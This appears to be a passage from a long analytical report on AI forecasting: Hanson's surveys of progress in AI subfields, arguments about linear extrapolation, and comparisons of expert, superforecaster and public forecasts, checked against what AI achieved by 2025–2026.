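Even the most experienced machine learning researchers implied a much earlier date than Hanson's respondents. Some of this gap is probably due to differences in subfield. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named, and the people who had chosen machine learning were working on methods that had recently taken off. The 2016 respondents also answered later than several of Hanson's, who responded in 2012 or 2013, before some of the recent progress.

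AI Impacts also separated people who had named a broad area, such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", from those who had named a narrow one, such as robotics. The broad answers implied 32 years and the narrow ones 44. The order should be the other way round, since machine learning as a whole can hardly reach human level 12 years before its typical part does. This result is consistent with specialization making progress look slow, but doesn't show that it does, because different people gave the broad and narrow answers, and someone whose longest-held area in 2016 was "deep learning" may well have been a newcomer. The figures are also inconsistent, since AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, which add up to more than the 107 it used.

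### Veterans and newcomers

Respondents with more or less experience were answering about different periods, so if progress had sped up, their answers should have differed. The effect of experience therefore doesn't by itself show that long work at the frontier makes people pessimistic.

Suppose a newcomer joined the accelerating field in the earlier example five years ago. The field had then gained 7 of the 300 units, leaving 293, and it has gained 8 since. The newcomer says the field has covered 8/293, or 2.7%, of the distance that remained in five years, while the veteran says it has covered 5% in 20 years, and both are correct.

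| | Years in the field | Fraction covered | Further years at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 20 | 5% | 380 |
| Newcomer | 5 | 2.7% | 178 |

The veteran and the newcomer both know exactly what has happened, and neither is biased. The veteran's extrapolation is more than twice as long as the newcomer's only because it averages in the slow early years. Both extrapolations are also far too long, since the field will reach human level in 21 years. So a difference between veterans' and newcomers' estimates doesn't prove that veterans underestimate progress or that newcomers overestimate it.

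The difference in the 2016 survey was bigger than the one in this example, however. Counted from 2016, when people answered, the veterans' median was 146 years and the newcomers' 28, a ratio of about five. How much of that could acceleration explain? The formula for the remaining time can also be written as

years in the field × (distance remaining / distance covered)

Two people who judge the same field accurately will agree on the distance remaining. The veteran has seen at least as much progress as the newcomer, unless the field went backward before the newcomer arrived. So if the veteran has worked in the field for 20 years and the newcomer for five, the veteran's figure can be at most four times the newcomer's, which is the ratio of their years in the field. For the veteran's figure to be five times as large, the veteran would need something like 25 years in the field against the newcomer's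 five or fewer, and nearly all of the progress would have had to happen in the newcomer's time.

That is conceivable for 2016. Picture-labeling programs had improved enormously in the previous six years, and someone who joined computer vision in 2011 had seen most of that improvement. But computer vision is an extreme case, and the same thing is unlikely to have happened in all 42 subfields that respondents named. Acceleration probably explains much of the gap between veterans and newcomers, but not all of it.

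AI Impacts suggests that the gap may exist because most of the progress really was recent, or because less experienced researchers overestimate how significant it is. At least two other explanations are possible. Veterans may misremember where their field stood 20 years ago and credit it with abilities it didn't have, which would shrink the progress they report. Veterans and newcomers may also work on different problems. New researchers go where things are moving, so a fast field fills up with people who have been there for four years, while a field that has been stuck since 1995 has mostly veterans left. Everyone could then be right about their own field, and the gap would reflect who works where.

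A fairly simple survey could settle the question by asking researchers in the same subfield to estimate progress since the same year. Any remaining difference between experienced and newer researchers would come from judgment or memory. The 2016 survey let each person's starting year vary, so its results can't show whether the difference came from judgment, memory or different starting years.

### What a straight line would require

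Mark Xu made a different argument against the extrapolation in an essay based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. He begins with an example in which you invest $1 at 10% a year and want $10 billion. After 217 years you will have $1 billion, a tenth of your goal. You will reach the goal in another 24 years, although a linear extrapolation would put it almost 2,000 years away.

You could instead measure your progress by how many times your money has multiplied by ten. You would then be a tenth of the way after 24 years, when you had $10, and multiplying 24 by ten would give the right answer. So linear extrapolation works only on a scale where growth is steady, and nobody knows what scale researchers have in mind when they say "5%".

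Xu and Shulman think that the resources behind AI progress have grown like the investment. In their example, the computing power for AI research rose a thousandfold over the 20 years a field took to cover 5–10% of the distance. If computing power keeps growing at that rate, anyone who expects the next 5–10% to take another 20 years is assuming that it will require another thousandfold increase, as will each later step.

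They then assume that, over the 372 years, the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year and the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years. By the end, the largest training run could use about 10⁵³ times as much computation as when they wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, so the total would be 10⁷⁶. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that physical limits would stop prices from falling that far. But they argue that 10⁷⁶ operations is vastly more than evolution needed to produce human intelligence, so an estimate that requires it must be wrong. The experienced machine learning researchers implied 142 years, which gives a total of 10⁴³. Xu and Shulman find that figure "more arguable" but still extremely high.

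If the resource requirement is absurd, the percentages must rise faster and faster as computing power grows, and the last few multiplications of that power must cover much of the distance to human level. Xu and Shulman compare this with evolution. Most people would probably say that a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee was much less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and their brains are less than ten times smaller than ours.

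The argument depends on AI progress being limited by computing power. If the field lacks ideas instead, a thousandfold increase in computation might help very little, and progress could stay slow. Hanson can't easily make this objection, though, because he has suggested that better algorithms mostly come from better hardware, which lets people try ideas that used to require too much computation.

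None of this contradicts the researchers Hanson asked. Xu and Shulman accept that a field may have covered 5% of the distance in 20 years and reject only Hanson's linear extrapolation from that figure. They also doubt that people think very hard about such survey questions, a doubt that applies to the percentages as much as to the dates.

### Hanson's defense of the veterans

Hanson didn't respond to a draft Xu sent him, but he has explained elsewhere why he trusts his respondents. The blogger Scott Alexander had complained that Hanson preferred his own informal survey to larger ones with better methods, which mostly gave earlier dates. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson agreed that researchers asked for a date tend to say 40 or 50 years, but argued that the answer isn't worth much. When a survey asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines,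 researchers gave times about twice as long as when it asked when machines could do nearly everything.

Hanson explains this with construal-level theory from psychology, which holds that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something abstract and far away. For example, most people expect to have a happy marriage, but they are less sure that their present relationship will get through next week. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for 20 years knows the remaining obstacles, so he thinks an estimate about those problems is a better basis for a forecast than a guess about AI in general.

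Yudkowsky, like Hanson, thinks that daily contact with unsolved problems makes human-level AI seem far off to researchers. Hanson treats this impression as knowledge, while Yudkowsky considers it a feeling that is weak evidence of how far off human-level AI really is. Both would predict a low percentage in the surveys, so the survey results don't show which of them is right.

Hanson said past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay roughly the same, and in 2019 he saw no sign that they had changed. He still held that view in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. He said on the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* podcast that excitement about AI returns roughly every 30 years and that the latest boom was probably past its peak.

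There is now some evidence that progress has sped up, at least in software. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR has since estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the speedup. Such a change would mean that Hanson's condition no longer holds for programming and AI research, though neither figure measures progress in robotics or teaching.

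Hanson was only a little less cautious later, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which he wrote when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He gave 2150 as his median date. He recalled that dramatic demonstrations had persuaded him to leave graduate school for AI in the 1980s, and that similar ones had appeared in every decade since 1950. He said he would start to worry about AI displacing people when AI earned a large share of what the economy pays for work; at the time, he said, its share was still tiny.

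In his blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that innovation grows with the economy and that the world's population may peak in about 30 years and then shrink. That would leave roughly 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation at familiar rates before a pause of centuries, and he calls reaching human-level AI by then "quite a challenge". Because he measures progress by economic growth rather than calendar years, he may accept that human-level AI needs far more resources than anyone has today. If so, his disagreement with Xu and Shulman is about how much more it needs.

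### Hanson's fields in late 2026

Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, went through the oldest answers about ten years after Hanson began collecting them. If progress had been linear, a field that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would have covered another 2.5% in the next ten. Christiano thought most of the fields he could judge had progressed far faster than that, and that the method was making "terrible predictions all over the place".

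Christiano tested analogical reasoning himself. Mitchell had worked on Copycat, a program that solves letter-string puzzles, such as what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. Christiano gave ten of these puzzles to an OpenAI language model, and it got nine right. Under Hanson's rule that a field should be defined as people conceived of it 20 years earlier, this is strong evidence of progress. But letter strings were always a simplified stand-in for analogy in general, and a model that solves them may still miss the similarity between two legal cases.

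Christiano's review has gaps. He skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what the term covered, and he had no measure for computer-assisted training. He suspected that Meese had been talking about how well scientists understand human vision, which isn't a subfield of AI. He was also judging other people's specialties, and had long thought that existing methods might scale up to human-level AI.

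The straight-line projection fails most clearly for language. It would have taken Cardie's 20% in 2013 to 33% by 2026 and to human level in 2093. If gains had doubled every five years, the field would have reached human level in about 2024. By late 2026, language models translate, summarize and answer questions about long documents at or near the level of a capable person, and it is difficult to name a language task from the 1990s that they can't do. People now use language mainly to give the models other kinds of work, such as running a research project, and the failures that matter are in judgment. Kautz, who told Hanson in 2016 that language was 10% of the way to human level, said in 2025 that most people, including AI researchers, underestimated the best systems.

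Robotic grasping has progressed much less. Dollar's answer in 2014 was under 1% of the distance to human level. At a constant rate, that would still be below 2% today. Even if gains doubled every five years, it would be less than 6%, and the field would reach human level no earlier than about 2047. Christiano found it hard to argue that the field had come less than 10% further in a decade, and thought that robots in simulation might already be roughly as good as people. In late 2026, real robots pick and pack goods in factories and warehouses, usually with familiar objects and a suitable layout, but they can't yet clear up an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a person.

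## Surveys that put similar questions to insiders and outsiders

Robin Hanson and AI Impacts asked only researchers, so their surveys can't show whether outsiders see AI progress differently. Since 2017, several teams have put the same or similar questions to both groups, but nearly always about the future rather than how fast AI has already improved. The earliest of these surveys and the largest recent one found gaps between the groups in opposite directions.

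### Researchers and news readers in 2017

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey of three groups, conducted over about two weeks in January and February 2017. The first group was 200 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The second was 101 robotics experts who had published at a leading robotics conference or were fellows of a professional society. The third was 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes news and opinion from universities, who followed a link at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players. These readers were not representative of the public, since 85% had a degree and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more.

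All three groups saw the same definition of HLMI, a computer that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. They gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The table shows their median answers.

| Chance of HLMI | AI conference authors | Robotics experts | News readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
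| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Counted from 2017, the AI authors' dates were 18, 44 and 92 years away, and the readers' were 9, 22 and 43. The AI authors therefore expected HLMI to take about twice as long as the readers did at each level of confidence. The two dates after 2100 are less reliable because respondents who wanted to give a year beyond 2100 could choose only "after 2100" or "never", and Walsh had to estimate the medians from those answers.

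The groups were closer on a more concrete question. Walsh listed 70 occupations and asked which were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The AI authors picked 31.1 on average, the robotics experts 29.0 and the readers 36.5. The article may have influenced the readers, since it also discussed a study of automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. The readers' median was 37 occupations, the number that Frey and Osborne's panel had marked as at risk in the same list.

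The result of a comparison like this depends heavily on who counts as an expert. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI about HLMI, using the same definition as Walsh. The respondents' median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, almost the same as that of the news readers Walsh counted as non-experts. Seventy-two of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI, and Walsh notes that this group typically gave earlier dates than the rest.

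### Two thousand Americans in 2018

People who answer a survey after reading an article about AI may be unusually excited by the subject. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans a similar question. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report for the AI governance research center GovAI, defines HLMI as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

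Zhang and Dafoe wanted to compare these answers with the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, so they combined them by the same method. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The Americans' average curve reached 50% in 2026, and the researchers' reached it in 2061. (The date of 2056 that AI Impacts gives for the researchers is the median person's, which need not match an average of everyone's probabilities.)

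The 35-year gap is partly a difference in definitions. The researchers were asked about machines that outperform all humans at every task, which is much harder than outperforming the median human at almost every task. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for this to explain much of it. They had also found something similar in a pilot survey in July 2017, where the median American gave human-level AI a 44% chance by 2027 and 62% by 2037.

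GovAI presents the pilot's wording as the researchers' definition, but the text that respondents saw describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is still a lower standard than machines that beat everyone at everything. The pilot shows that Americans gave early dates under two different wordings, but not what dates they would have given for the higher standard. Walsh's survey is better evidence that definitions don't fully explain the gap, because his three groups read the same definition and still differed by more than two decades.

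The form of the question may also have made the public's forecast earlier. Walsh asked for a year, whereas Zhang and Dafoe named a year and asked for a probability. Someone with no idea when HLMI will arrive might write "50%" to express that, and if the year named is 2028, the answer counts as a very early forecast. The median for 2028 was 54%, close to what such people would produce. They can't have been the only respondents, though, since the median rose to 88% for 2068.

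The sample included 195 people with a degree in computing or engineering, and for the near future they answered much like everyone else. Their median answer was 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038. For 2068 it was only 73%, compared with 88% among people without such a degree. Most of these graduates were presumably outsiders to AI research, so a technical education alone doesn't seem to produce the late dates that researchers gave.

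### The panel in which experts expected more

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which started in June 2025, is a much more careful survey. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute found them through citation counts, highly rated conference papers, contributions to leading models and jobs at research organizations. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had taken part in its earlier studies, and weighted the public's answers to match the country's population.

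Strictly speaking, only the computer scientists and industry members are insiders, and they make up 152 of the 339 experts. The institute gives the four kinds of expert equal weight, so insiders account for about half of every "expert" figure.

The institute surveys its panel about once a month. It shows participants past data for each question, explains how it will decide the answer and pays prizes for accuracy. In the first three rounds, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median member of the public spent 29 minutes.

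Murphy and colleagues compared the public's forecasts with experts' on 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Most questions covered several dates and levels of confidence, which gave 68 forecasts. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the remaining 9%. The 68 forecasts aren't independent, since many belong to the same question.

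| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
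| Chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030 | 23% | 26% |

(The last two rows are averages and the others are medians.)

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that a doctoral student might spend several days on, and it is the only item in the table that measures ability alone. The share of work hours depends just as much on whether employers adopt AI, and the share of drug sales depends just as much on clinical trials and regulators. A person who expected very capable AI but slow hospitals could give a low answer for drugs. But the gap on FrontierMath is large, so expectations of slow adoption can't fully explain the public's answers.

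The medians also don't show how much the groups overlap. Knowing that someone is an expert tells you rather little about their forecast. Across these forecasts, a random expert would predict faster progress than a random member of the public 58% of the time, leaving ties aside. For work hours, the figure is about 65%.

Murphy and colleagues considered whether members of the public gave low forecasts because they hadn't tried hard or hadn't understood the questions. They compared people who had forecast accurately in other studies with people who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress.

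In the last row of the table, the public gave the "rapid progress" scenario slightly more weight than the experts did, although it had given lower forecasts on most of the specific questions. In this scenario, by 2030 AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. Participants divided 100% between this scenario, a moderate one and a slow one. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that even the slow scenario is more optimistic than several other forecasts. If so, people who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no suitable option, which makes the three-point difference between the groups hard to interpret.

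### The surveys of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how long METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so all three groups expected it to at least double in about eight months.

The other question was when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Going from h hours to eight takes log₂(8/h) doublings, so one can calculate how fast each group expected progress to be after 2026.

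| Group | Doublings needed after 2026 | Year they expected eight hours | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.2 | 2028 | A little over a year |
| Experts | 1.2 | 2030 | About three years |
| Public | 1.4 | 2037 | About seven years |

All the groups expected a slowdown, but the public expected an extreme one. The public predicted that the time horizon would double in eight months and then take seven years to double again. It seems more likely that many people answered the two questions separately, without checking one against the other, than that they had reasons to think progress would suddenly become harder. The groups hardly differed about the rest of 2026, and nearly all of the gap came from what they expected later.

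On eight-hour tasks, the two groups of outsiders, superforecasters and the public, disagreed more with each other than either did with the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has published two later rounds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. This question doesn't measure progress, but the public's lower figure makes it harder to argue that its forecasts simply express dislike of AI, because people who answered out of dislike would have rated a disaster as likely.

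The most recent round, from June and July 2026, separates the pace of AI from its effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists had to assume a certain pace of AI progress up to 2030 and then forecast what would follow. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow progress, and 500,000 with rapid progress. The public and the superforecasters both expected a smaller difference between slow and rapid progress. Because the question fixed the pace, disagreement about how fast AI would improve can't explain this gap. Some of the public's low forecasts in earlier rounds may likewise reflect doubts about what AI can change in the world.

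### Seventy-one statements in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked about a far wider range of developments. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI would do or be in ten years, such as "promotes innovation" or "destroys humanity". They surveyed 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", which the researchers converted to a scale from −100 to +100.

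Experts generally thought the developments more likely than the public did, with an average rating of 25.2 compared with the public's 12.7. Experts gave the higher rating to 50 of the 71 statements, and the public to the other 21. These are some of the largest and most informative differences.

| In ten years, AI… | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +87 | +39 |
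| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +47 |
| teaches students | +67 | +24 |
| is humorous | +44 | −18 |
| learns faster than humans | +42 | +61 |
| independently writes scientific articles | +19 | +44 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | +18 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

On the whole, experts expected more of AI in particular jobs, while the public expected more of the sweeping changes familiar from science fiction. Experts' higher expectations included bad outcomes, such as criminals misusing AI (+91 against the public's +68) and AI favoring certain groups of people (+67 against +13).

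Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a gap of 20 points on a single statement could be due to chance. The ratings also don't give probabilities or dates, and a person who put "is more intelligent than humans" one step above the middle of the scale may have been thinking of chess, exams or wisdom. Of the 119 experts, 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

### Optimism about AI

Pew Research Center has also asked American AI experts and the public what effect AI will have on the country over the next 20 years, and the experts were far more optimistic. This doesn't show that experts see faster progress, because a person can expect even modest AI to have a good effect. Like the polls on whether AI is developing too fast, the question doesn't measure how fast people think AI is progressing.

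The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a similar question alongside its forecasts in spring 2026, when 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The superforecasters were the most optimistic group, but in the panel's first three rounds they had predicted less progress than the experts far more often than they had predicted more. In Germany, Brauner and colleagues found that experts who thought AI developments likely also tended to rate them more positively, but found no such link among the public. Using optimism to measure expected progress may therefore work roughly for experts but be meaningless for the public.

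### Why the direction changed

Researchers' forecasts moved earlier, but not by enough to explain the reversal on their own. In the 2016 survey their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2061, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047. The American public's date in 2018 was 2026, so if nothing else had changed, the researchers' date would still have been about two decades later than the public's.

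For a reversal, the public would also have had to start expecting AI to take longer, or the questions would have had to differ. There is some evidence that people outside the field have become more doubtful. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 people in Sweden between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those put it more than 20 years away. Six years earlier, the median American had given a similar development a 54% chance of happening within a decade.

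The two surveys took place in different countries, and the Swedish question covered every job, including physical ones, which is a harder milestone to reach. In the Swedish survey, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, a larger share than expected machines that could do every job. These answers can be consistent, since a superintelligent program might still be unable to fix a roof, but they show how much the choice of milestone can change a result. Fors Connolly and colleagues didn't survey experts, so their study can't show which group would have expected slower progress.

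The reversal probably didn't happen because the surveys counted different people as experts, though they did. Walsh surveyed people who publish on AI and robotics, while more than half of the institute's experts are economists or policy specialists. The Müller and Bostrom survey shows that the choice of experts can shift a forecast date by 20 years. But Murphy and colleagues found hardly more differences among their four kinds of expert than chance would produce. The German experts were all academics who worked on AI, and they also had higher expectations than the public on average.

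People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about advanced AI, made up 28% of the institute's expert respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed.

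The questions have changed more than the experts. In 2017 and 2018 they were about a single general milestone, often decades away, while the panel's questions are mostly about particular measurements, such as a test score or a share of taxi rides. The German survey suggests that this matters, because the same people gave both kinds of answer within ten minutes. Driverless cars are an example, since it is easy to believe that cars will drive themselves without having any idea how many will be on the road. The German public rated "independently drives automobiles" slightly higher than the experts did, at +69 against +60. But when the American panel had to estimate what share of ride-hailing trips such cars would provide in 2030, the public's figure was little more than half the experts'.

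Specific questions alone don't reverse the gap. Walsh's list of 70 occupations was specific, and the news readers still expected more automation than the researchers did. The newer questions' focus on the near future doesn't explain the reversal either. If it did, the public would be furthest behind the experts on the nearest dates and would catch up with or overtake them on distant ones. In the panel, the public instead fell behind on the later dates. It expected AI-discovered drugs to have a larger share of sales than experts did in 2027, and a smaller share in 2040. It agreed with the experts about time horizons at the end of 2026, but its forecast for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than theirs.

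The past data shown to the panel may also have lowered the public's forecasts. Before estimating how many work hours AI would assist in 2030, participants saw that the current figure was 2%. (A later version of the source study put it at about 4%.) A person who knows little about AI might reasonably go slightly above 2%, while an expert might have reasons to go further. Participants in the 2018 survey had no such figure. But the German survey didn't supply past data either, and its experts still rated most statements higher than the public did, so experts can give higher answers even without past data.

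People who are unsure may stay close to whatever neutral point a question has, and this more general version of the idea fits more of the evidence. When Zhang and Dafoe asked for a probability, the neutral point was 50%, which made the public's forecast for 2028 look very early. In the panel, it is often the current figure, which makes the public's forecasts look slow. On the German scale it is the middle, so unsure people would rate unlikely developments higher than experts do and likely ones lower. The results largely match this. The experts thought 19 of the 71 statements more unlikely than likely, and the public rated 15 of those higher than the experts did, but only 6 of the other 52.

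A habit of choosing the middle answer could thus make the public seem to expect fast progress in one survey and slow progress in another, even if people's beliefs about AI stayed the same. The habit doesn't explain every result. Walsh's readers had no obvious middle to choose, yet they gave dates about half as far away as the researchers'. Among the six remaining German statements, the public was further from the middle than the experts on those about AI learning faster than humans, writing scientific articles and driving cars. A survey could test the idea by showing past data to a random half of its participants and asking both halves the same question.

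## Whose expectations came closer to what happened

Forecasts are more useful than opinions for judging whether researchers underestimate AI progress, because anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. A difference of opinion doesn't show which group is right, since the group with the slower estimate may be better informed. Researchers and outsiders have both made many forecasts about AI since 2019, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the two groups' accuracy.

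### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before ChatGPT came out. In it, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The domain experts knew one of these subjects well, but did not necessarily build AI systems.

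By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was a gold-level performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students.

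| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the experts' probabilities had been right, about one of the four results should have happened, and all four did. Both groups therefore expected too little, and the superforecasters expected much less than the experts. (The tournament also had questions on other indicators of AI progress, so these four may be the more surprising ones.)

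The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and a fair estimate of their overall advantage is nearer to that range than to the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would be valid only if the results were independent. Language models improved quickly, which raised all the scores together, so the four questions are closer to a single question than to four separate ones.

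The experts may also have been closer for a reason unrelated to their knowledge of AI. If they tend to expect rapid progress from any new technology, their forecasts will be more accurate for the ones that advance quickly. On climate technology, they again expected more progress than the superforecasters, but were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the experts expected 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

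Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the third percentile. This score combines all subjects, so it doesn't show whether the public expected too much or too little of AI.

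Two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The medians of everyone's forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but they didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

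### Test scores and other signs of progress

An earlier set of forecasts shows that people can expect too little of AI on one measure and too much on another. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, a website that lets anyone forecast events and combines their forecasts into one prediction. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the forecasts on those questions for bias.

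Prieto tested for bias by checking where the true values fell within the combined predictions, each of which gives a probability distribution over possible values. If the predictions have no bias, the true value should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution on a tenth of the questions, in the next tenth equally often, and so on. If forecasters expect too little, the true values will pile up at the top. Prieto found no sign of bias across all the questions. But test scores were higher than predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less than predicted. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain the difference.

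Prieto himself gives reasons to doubt the obvious reading, that AI kept getting better at tests without having as much effect elsewhere. One of the computing questions was about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The forecasts also weren't very good. They beat an even spread of probability over the possible values about 70% of the time, but their average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site.

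A few years later, people who worked in AI were better at predicting test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what AI achieved by the end of 2025 with the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 there would be HLMI, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

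| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

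The forecasters did much better than the tournament's participants had in 2022. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. The FrontierMath and SWE-bench forecasts were easier, though, because OpenAI's o3 had already raised those scores to 24% and 72% by the time some people answered.

They forecast revenue and public opinion badly. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to at most about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, so this group of mostly insiders overestimated how much outsiders would care about AI.

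Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the early questions was also not consistently related to how large they thought the long-term risks were. Accurately predicting next year's scores does not guarantee an accurate forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

### What became of the panel's forecasts

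The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, started in 2025, asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. Many of the forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but AI has already exceeded some of them.

The clearest case is FrontierMath. The median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI passed both forecasts more than four years early, and the public's forecast was further off. Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, were also too low. Todd, a member of the panel, forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters or the public. The best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

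The panel's forecasts were closer on how people use AI. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. The public's slower forecasts were therefore seriously wrong about what AI can do, but so far they have been less wrong about its effects.

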